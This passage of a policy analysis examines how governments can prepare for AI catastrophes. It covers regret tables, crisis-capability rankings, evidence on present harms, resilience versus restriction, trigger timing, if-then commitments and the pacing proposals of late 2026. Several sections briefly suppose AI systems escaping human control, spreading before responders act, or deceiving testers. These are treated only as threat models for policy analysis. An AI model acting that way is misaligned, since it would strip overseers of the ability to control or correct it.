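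Robust Decision Making can also show that an argument depends on one questionable assumption. When Congress debated whether to renew federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the agencies' conclusion depended on assuming Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. If Congress paid almost any share of their losses, the insurance would save taxpayers money.

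RAND chose both examples to promote its own method, so they show what the method can do but not how often it succeeds. In both, engineers had models of water supplies that they could check against past droughts, whereas nobody has a tested model of how an escaped AI system would spread. A computer could still generate thousands of AI futures, but they would all depend on its programmers' assumptions.

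### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applied these ideas to AI using people's judgement instead of a computer model. Mengesha had already recommended Robust Decision Making for AI in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), which argues that AI companies' safety policies work well for deciding whether to release their own models but adapt poorly to events outside the company.

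The team wanted to know which government capabilities would be useful in many different crises. They were wary of picking scenarios by hand because American emergency planners had once used a set of 15 in which 12 were about terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. So for each of their four classes of threat, they chose three yes/no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. This gave eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, though the finished library had slightly fewer scenarios.

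The team listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off AI systems already in use. They had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability was needed, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and how much harm it would do. They then ranked the capabilities by how many scenarios each was useful in, under five rules:

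| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| Useful without backfiring | It at least partly helps and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It at least partly helps and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It at least partly helps and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | As above, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

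The rankings were similar under most rules. Mobilizing government institutions and working with other countries came near the top almost every time. If a full study found the same, a government could start on these before agreeing how likely a catastrophe is or how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five rules use the same "at least partly helps" requirement. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, getting institutions into action qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination therefore helps in many crises but is rarely enough to stop one. A government that mainly feared the worst outcomes might reasonably start with the power to cut systems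 off.

All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared before a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were essential at the same time, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail. In a biological or cyber crisis, existing institutions could handle more of the response without special preparation.

Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on these results. They rated the capabilities themselves, with no more than two ratings for each, and many ratings were informed guesses about things no government has ever done. A full study would need thousands of judgements. The method also ranks capabilities without showing how much to spend on each, and it assumes a generally competent government.

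They also acknowledge that leaving out probabilities isn't neutral. If every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines how much weight each danger gets. With eight scenarios in each of four classes, biological threats make up a quarter of the total. Adding eight more biological scenarios would raise that share to 40%, even if nobody thought such attacks had become more likely. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, the team chose the most severe one, which also affects the ranking. They accept that another team would have drawn up a different set.

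### Preparing too little and too much

People who want governments to prepare for AI catastrophes often argue that preparing too little is a far worse mistake than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues apply this argument to the early arrival of human-level AI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and safety failures could do great harm. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared will have hired experts and built testing centres earlier than necessary, but both would still be useful.

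But this comparison weighs a disaster against the least burdensome kind of preparation. Strict rules that arrive too early can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, keep useful open models off the market and stop people using AI to defend computer networks. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues think officials easily underestimate these harms because they are spread out and slow to appear, while a catastrophe is vivid. They add that the argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending.

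In the invented table, the argument works well for response capacity, where preparing unnecessarily costs 5 and failing to prepare costs an extra 700 in a catastrophe. It is much weaker for moving from capacity to strict limits, which costs 245 if there is no catastrophe and saves 150 if there is one. Campaigners are therefore mistaken if they use the first comparison to argue for strict limits.

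Sarma and colleagues would choose measures that are useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route. They recommend that governments develop technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international cooperation. They would regularly review measures that depend on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, as the evidence changes.

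### Do robust measures settle the matter?

Whether a policy is robust depends on which futures someone tests it in. Sarma and colleagues also recommend supporting American AI research continuously, whatever the timeline. That looks sensible if the main danger is falling behind a rival. But an official who also considers a future where faster research leaves too little time to make AI safe won't find the policy robust, because the same support could help cause the catastrophe.

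The invented table also omits a possible future: a fast catastrophe in which AI systems spread before emergency teams can respond. Response capacity would then lower the loss only from 1,000 to 950.

| Policy | No catastrophe | Slower catastrophe | Fast catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Build response capacity | 5 | 300 | 950 | 750 |
| Strict limits | 250 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

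A government that minimises regret would now choose strict limits, however unlikely the fast catastrophe is. If the slower catastrophe has a 10% chance, a government that minimises expected loss would prefer strict limits to capacity only if the fast one had more than about a 21% chance.

People who disagree about the probability will therefore also disagree about which futures to include. A sceptic will say that a fast catastrophe is too far-fetched to list, and a worried expert will say that leaving it out is reckless. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic doesn't settle this, because deciding whether a threat is realistic means roughly judging how probable it is.

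Officials can at least make the disagreement visible by letting each side add futures, then publishing the results with and without the disputed ones. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to reject one policy in favour of another. In this example, that person would have to believe that the chance of a fast catastrophe is above 21%. People who put the chance at 1% would therefore choose the same policy as people who put it at 10%.

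A robust policy can still fail. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, notes that even a policy with no regret may end badly, because regret only compares it with the other options. Strict limits have no regret in the fast catastrophe, but the country still loses 200. If every policy on the list is weak, officials should look for a better one.

A robust policy can also be too weak because there is too little time to carry it out. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start immediately, beginning with the quickest measures. That is good advice, but quick measures may not be strong enough for a fast catastrophe.

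A government could build capacity now and prepare strict limits to impose only if warning signs appeared, much as the water agency planned to adjust its plan every five years. This would avoid most of the cost of the limits if AI proved safe, but it would work only if the warning came early enough to act on. If a fast catastrophe might come with no warning, the government must decide in advance whether to pay an extra $245 billion for limits that may prove unnecessary or risk losing an extra $750 billion without them.

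## Does planning for catastrophe come at the expense of likelier harms?

Critics of catastrophe planning say it draws attention, money and new laws away from harms AI is already causing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that the White House and Downing Street had begun discussing whether AI threatens humanity's existence when the journal *Nature* published a 2023 editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The criticism is plausible, because a ministry with few AI specialists can't have them all work on engineered pandemics and also investigate fraud. But whether this happens in practice, and how much present harm comes from AI, are empirical questions.

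### Harms already under way

Workers' share of income is falling, but AI has probably had little to do with it so far. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that American workers received 52.8% of the income from business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. In early 2000 they received 63.9%. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 percentage points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks America's recent productivity gains also predate AI. The share fell by almost a point between the first and second quarters of 2026, but a single quarter can't show whether AI was the cause.

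The link to AI is firmer for fraud. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the number at 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of all reported losses from online crime. iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes the FBI's warning that the count may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message. But some of these scams would have worked without AI, so not all of the $893 million is extra harm caused by AI.

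Some users of companion chatbots come to harm, but it is hard to say how much of that harm the chatbots cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found growing loneliness among a small share of users, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Even a small share could be a lot of people, since 1% of 20 million users is 200,000.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

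The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ only in topic.

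Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious those outcomes would be. Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the third experiment, which asked for all three kinds of rating, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

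One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will probably produce a few positive results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. A weak distraction effect is still possible, but three experiments of this size would probably have detected a strong one.

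However, participants in these experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from following years of news coverage. Parliaments also have limited time to debate dangers, whereas participants can rate all of them as more serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the question as unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide well-documented social and environmental harms. Their claim is about official priorities rather than public opinion, so it could be true even if the experiments' findings are correct.

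Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The test didn't measure whether these messages distract people from other harms, but messages that mobilise people so little are unlikely to.

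Another version of this objection is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment and hype, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It gives more weight to the worry that technology executives will resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead. None of these studies tried to compare what governments did about ordinary AI harms before and after they took up catastrophic ones, which researchers would need to do to settle whether planning for catastrophe takes money and legislation away from those ordinary harms.

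### Resilience or restriction?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should worry less about who can obtain powerful AI and more about how well society copes with it. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. If they are right, inequality, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover.

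Resilience here means a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. The alternative, nonproliferation, limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor use fake emails to explain why they prefer resilience. A marketer and a thief can ask an AI model for the same persuasive email, so a rule strict enough to stop the thief would also stop the marketer. Resilience measures such as spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people no matter who or what wrote the email.

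They also think nonproliferation would be fragile. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the limits. If only a few companies could build powerful models, thousands of products would rely on each model, and attackers who found a flaw in one could exploit all the products that used it. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

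The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked what would happen if it was wrong (Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan answered that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They add that the US government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as outside audits, which they blame on its general difficulty in passing laws and coordinating agencies. If they are right, political paralysis may be hindering work on ordinary harms more than catastrophe planning is.

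Their own account of the history of computer security points to a weakness in the argument. When worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and companies learned to defend themselves only after billions of dollars in damage. Society could learn that way because it recovered from each attack, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic or from AI systems that nobody can shut down.

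AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the related argument that ordinary defences may work against AI of roughly human ability but fail against something much more capable. It also gives the example of March 2020, when some commentators thought COVID-19 was too speculative to worry about because nobody had shown that it would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. By the time they had proof, it was too late to prepare. Being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe, though the example doesn't show how much precaution is justified.

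Resilience also requires institutions that many countries don't have. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* argues that most of the developing world can't adapt to powerful, poorly secured AI by 2030. An American company that releases a dangerous model because American hospitals are ready for it may expose unprepared hospitals in other countries.

### How likely trends could lead to catastrophe

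A government may not have to choose between addressing likely harms and unlikely catastrophes if the harms make catastrophes more probable. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) was an early attempt to connect the two. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a war or pandemic, and a 10% chance of never recovering from one. Its yearly risk of permanent collapse is 0.2%. If AI-generated falsehoods leave people so distrustful that the chance of not recovering doubles, the yearly risk becomes 0.4%, even though AI caused none of the shocks. Over 20 years, the risk of collapse would be about 8% instead of about 4%.

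In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which small disruptions weaken institutions and aggravate one another until a modest shock causes a collapse. In the paper's story, set in 2040, fake news has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A society could probably survive any one of these, but the story doesn't show how likely they are to happen together.

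*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. Governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both depend on human work. A state funded by workers' taxes has to keep those workers productive and fairly content. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't, and workers will no longer receive most of the income. The winning companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and culture.

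Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, the obvious remedy, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. People might eventually be unable to influence any important decision or even secure what they need to live, without any AI system plotting against them.

None of this is inevitable. Norway, for example, stayed a democracy after it found oil. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Narayanan and Kapoor take many of the same trends very seriously but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

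The record-low labour share is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because most of the recent fall came before modern AI. It also isn't directly comparable with the share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as staying near 60% of GDP for over a century, since theirs covers the whole economy and the 52.8% covers only businesses. It would be stronger evidence if workers' share fell further in industries that adopted AI quickly than in similar ones that adopted it slowly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture they produce.

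High numbers on all these measures would show dependence on AI, but people might still be able to reverse it. Stronger evidence would be a government finding that it could no longer remove AI from a public service when voters wanted it to. For accumulative risk, researchers could check whether power grids, banks and elections take longer to recover from small disruptions as they rely more on AI. Without tests like these, anyone could present a cause they already favour as catastrophe prevention.

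### Measures that serve both aims

People who disagree sharply about the future of AI can still agree on many policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind *AI 2027* to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They all want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These policies don't depend on one of their shared forecasts, that AI would be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, which already looks too cautious after the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

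The first four measures in the table serve both aims, and the last three can set them against each other.

| Measure | Effect on likelier harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals new scams and faulty products | Reveals near misses |
| Outside testing of models | Finds bias and harmful advice | Finds deception and help with weapons |
| Better security for hospitals, power grids and small public bodies | Reduces everyday cybercrime | Makes a crippling attack harder |
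| Disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment | Help with natural outbreaks | Help contain an engineered one |
| Limits on open models | Reduce competition and access, but may hinder some criminals | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities |
| Licences for powerful models | Favour companies that can afford the paperwork | Let a government stop an unsafe project |
| Delays to new applications | Hold back useful tools as well as harmful ones | Allow time for testing |

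Whether a measure serves both aims also depends on its details. If companies had to report only incidents that cost more than $1 billion, their reports would leave out ordinary scams. Testers who check only whether a chatbot helps with bioweapons won't notice if it harms a lonely teenager. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones, but officials have to check that it does. Catastrophe planning could easily crowd out likelier harms when someone decides what a shared system will cover.

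Licensing has a similar problem. A $5 million licence is a trivial expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but takes half the revenue of one with $10 million. A government could exempt small companies, but as training gets cheaper, some small companies will be able to build models that once only large companies could afford.

### Should a government delay an open model?

Open models may create the sharpest conflict. Researchers and small companies can study them and build on them cheaply, but nobody can withdraw a model after its release if it turns out to be dangerous.

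In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a compromise. She opposes permanent restrictions because the cost of matching any given AI ability falls so fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. But there is always some delay between the first model with a dangerous ability appearing and everyone being able to get one. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences.

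Suppose a company wants to publish a model that could help people design pathogens or attack hospitals. All the figures here are invented:

- A foreign rival will publish an equally capable model in a year, whatever the government does.
- Delaying the release until then would cost the public $8 billion in lost benefits.
- With such a model openly available, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion in damage.
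- New defences would take a year to build, cost $3 billion and halve that chance.
- Once built, they would also prevent $1 billion a year in losses from ordinary cybercrime and disease.

The table gives the expected net cost of each policy over five years, in billions of dollars. The last column is for a sceptic who puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1%.

| Policy | 1% yearly chance | 0.1% yearly chance |
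|---|---|---|
| Release now, no new defences | 50 | 5 |
| Release now, build defences | 29 | 2 |
| Delay a year, no new defences | 48 | 12 |
| Delay a year, build defences | 27 | 9 |

Both officials should want the defences. By the sceptic's estimate, they prevent only $2 billion in expected losses from a catastrophic attack, which is less than they cost, but they also save $4 billion on ordinary crime and disease, which makes them worthwhile. The officials disagree only about the delay, which saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.8%. Even by the worried official's estimate, the delay saves $2 billion and the defences save $21 billion, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. Keeping the ban after the rival had published its model would prevent almost no attacks.

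Delaying the release matters less if the rival is close behind. If the rival is only three months behind, the country is still exposed for nine of the twelve months it takes to build the defences, at an expected cost of $7.5 billion. The government could avoid that only by starting on the defences earlier, for instance when tests of unreleased models first reveal the dangerous ability.

These calculations cover only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system acting on its own. Suppose the same 1% yearly risk came from the model escaping human control, the new defences did nothing to reduce it, and a year of research could produce a safer design that halved it. Releasing the model immediately would then cost an expected $50 billion over five years and waiting would cost $28 billion, so delaying would help far more than the defences. But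 that assumes the rival also uses the safer design, which no government can ensure by restricting only its own companies.

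## When should governments act, and on what signal?

Some precautions, such as better security for hospital computers, are worth having on almost any estimate of the danger. Strict limits on AI development have large downsides and help only if the danger is real. Governments therefore have reason to wait for more evidence before imposing them, but by then it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The evidence is also hard to assess, so a government that waits may still not get a clear answer.

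### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value when it brings information that could change the decision. Suppose a rule would cost the economy $100 billion and prevent a $1 trillion disaster if AI is dangerous. Officials think there is a 20% chance that it is. Introducing the rule now would prevent an expected loss of $200 billion, for an expected net gain of $100 billion.

Now suppose a year of research would show for certain whether AI is dangerous. If officials wait for it, they pay for the rule only if they need it, and the expected gain is 0.2 × ($1,000 billion − $100 billion), or $180 billion. That is $80 billion more than the expected gain from adopting the rule now, even though adopting it now would also be worthwhile.

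But the disaster might happen during that year. If AI is dangerous and disaster has a probability *q* of striking before the research is finished, the gain from waiting falls to $180 billion × (1 − *q*). Waiting is then better only if *q* is below about 44%. If the research has an even chance of giving an answer, the limit drops to 22%. If officials would learn nothing from it, any chance of an early disaster makes waiting worse than acting now.

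Delay is dangerous here because nobody can undo the disaster. If society could repair most of the damage afterwards, officials could wait much longer. Rules can also be hard to undo, because companies adapt to them and then lobby to keep them, which is a reason to wait. Suppose officials could repeal the rule after a year if the research showed AI to be safe, and recover half its cost. Acting now would then gain an expected $140 billion instead of $100 billion, and waiting would be better only if *q* was below 22%. A rule that expires unless parliament renews it is therefore easier to justify early than a permanent one.

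The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new one will cause a disaster, but people become more confident that it is safe as time passes without one. If a disaster happens, it harms the sectors that have adopted the new technology, and some of them can't switch back.

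The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as confidence grows. Sectors where a failure would do little damage should go first, so AI might write advertisements for years before it ran a power grid. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. A single tax on the technology helps but usually isn't enough, because the sectors differ.

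Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's productivity gains. Faster improvement then raises the possible damage. It also puts more of the benefit in the future, where a short delay now barely affects it.

The model fits some AI risks better than others. It assumes that the damage depends on which sectors use the technology, but an AI system could escape from its developer's computers before any hospital or bank had adopted it, and slower adoption wouldn't prevent that. The model also assumes that years without a disaster are evidence of safety, but AI systems keep changing, so the record of earlier systems may not apply to later ones.

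### Working back from the danger

A trigger is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that starts a review or a specified action. To be useful, it has to come early enough for the government to finish responding before the danger arrives.

Suppose officials expect AI to become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a human expert 100 hours, and they plan to start work on a law at a warning sign six months before that point. If the law takes 24 months to pass and enforce, it will come 18 months too late, so the trigger has to come 18 months earlier.

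METR found that the length of software task AI could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, 18 months is about 2.6 doublings, which means a sixfold increase. The trigger therefore has to sit at about one-sixth of the warning level, or one-eleventh of the dangerous level. In general, if the response takes *L* months and the ability doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be at

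dangerous level × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

Progress has been faster since then, so the table also shows the result for a four-month doubling time.

| Time the government needs | Trigger if the ability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 6 months | 55 hours | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 74 hours | 59 hours |

If the doubling time is four months, a government that needs two years to act should start six doublings before AI reaches the level that worries these officials. AI would then be able to complete tasks of 1.6 hours, 1/64 of that level. Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours in the spring of 2026, so such a government should already have started. But many things could stop AI from progressing from 1.6 hours to the level that worries officials. An early trigger gives more time but is weaker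 evidence that the danger is coming.

Governments can ease this problem by responding faster. A parliament could spend the 24 months now on passing a law whose powers take effect only after a trigger is met. If ministers could then bring those powers into force within three months, they could wait until AI reached 59 or 74 hours, when they would know far more. Passing such a law takes political effort, but it imposes few costs on companies until ministers use the powers.

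The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that officials learn about each advance immediately. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before outsiders test it, a six-month warning shrinks to two months. Some abilities also appear abruptly, in which case a trigger based on steady doubling gives less warning than planned.

### If-then commitments

AI companies already use such triggers in their own safety policies. In an "if-then commitment", a developer names a dangerous ability in advance (the "if") and the safeguards it will adopt when a model reaches it (the "then"). Mengesha and colleagues note that the idea was first proposed for countries. It is attractive because it settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when the ability will arrive.

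Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted such commitments. Anthropic sorts its models by "AI Safety Level", OpenAI rates them "High" or "Critical" for particular risks, and DeepMind watches for "Critical Capability Levels". According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, all three companies promise in their policies to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards aren't ready, and they specify who decides. OpenAI's "High" rating for chemical and biological risk, which most forecasters hadn't expected, shows that companies sometimes report crossing their own thresholds.

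These policies are much less useful as a warning system for governments. The thresholds differ substantially between developers, and Mengesha and colleagues find that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A company that stops at a threshold also falls behind rivals that don't. Anthropic's policy therefore lets the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor has passed the same threshold without them. That is understandable, but if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could end up setting the standard for all of them.

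Uncertainty about a threshold can also stop people cooperating even when they want to. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites laboratory games based on climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each player expected the others to hold back, and so held back too. AI companies that disagree about which abilities are dangerous are in a similar position, though they can talk to each other and there are far fewer of them than there are countries.

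A threshold set too low causes false alarms, which erode trust and build pressure to relax the rules, while one set too high lets harm accumulate before anyone reacts. Companies therefore have reasons to keep their triggers vague, and vague promises are also easier to get out of.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a public registry to make such promises more definite. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Organisations could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to shut a system down. Someone would still have to judge whether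 a trigger had been met and whether a company should lose its bond.

### Different signals for different policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use different signals for security and for employment. Security policy should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even if nobody is selling them yet. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Officials therefore need access to models before release, and people with the skill to test them. A model that finds software flaws, however, may help defenders more than attackers, so officials should check which group benefits more before they act.

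Governments can wait for observed effects, such as falling wages or layoffs, before acting on jobs, because disruption to employment usually takes years and they can adjust as they go. Sarma and colleagues make an exception for the systems that would deliver the help. Better unemployment insurance and larger retraining programmes take years to legislate and build, so a government that waited for mass layoffs to start on them would leave workers unprotected during the worst period. If AI automated most office work very quickly, retraining might not be enough, since there might be few new jobs to train for.

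An economic signal also has to distinguish AI's effects from those of other causes. For example, if a law had promised AI adjustment payments whenever American workers' share of business income fell below 55%, payments could have started years before ChatGPT existed.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should prompt governments to revisit any plan that assumes slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also want officials to check such indicators far more often than once a year.

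However, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests their designers expected to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these milestones. People argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues therefore value indicators mainly for keeping the assessment regular and giving officials a shared vocabulary.

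Another explanation for this history is that no government had promised to act when AI passed a bar exam. It shows that governments can easily ignore milestones when no plan is attached to them, but it is weak evidence about triggers written into law. A middle course would make the review automatic and leave the response to judgement. For example, when AI completed a three-week project, a minister would have 30 days to explain to parliament what the government would do or why it would do nothing. A false alarm would then take up a month of officials' time.

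### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began to propose triggers and delays for their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would postpone great benefits. But Amodei also wants the industry to slow down, and sets out principles for legislation that include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit.

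The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so Amodei tries to draw a line between routine help and a model that designs its successor without humans understanding how. Under the proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

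One advantage of a waiting period over an ordinary threshold is that nobody has to know in advance which level of ability is dangerous. Testers get the same amount of time for every big step in ability. But someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

Anthropic also delayed training its own next model. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed the start from November to January, by at least six weeks, because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies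 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
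| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay, so when training starts, the company can use any better methods its researchers have found and make up most of the lost time.

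These estimates are uncertain, and the group's model has previously underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The figures for the waits also assume that companies apply the waits to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The estimate of two to three days covers only the delay in capabilities. Anthropic made the change mainly to gain time for security and alignment work, and six weeks for that work could be worthwhile even if the model arrived almost as soon as it would have otherwise. A reader of StanislavKrym's post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

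The delays look short compared with the time governments need. In the earlier example, the law came 18 months too late. Postponing the danger by five months would close less than a third of that gap, and postponing it by three days would close about half a percent. But if parliament had already passed the law and ministers needed only three months to bring it into force, a 90-day wait would be about long enough. The value of a waiting period therefore depends on whether the government has prepared a response it can put in place during that time.

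Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, research would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Their disagreement about how long safety research will take matters far more here than the choice between 60 days and 90.

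They also differ on what signal should prompt governments to act. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects endless arguments over how to use it, since the science of assessing such risks is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

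### Can one number set the pace?

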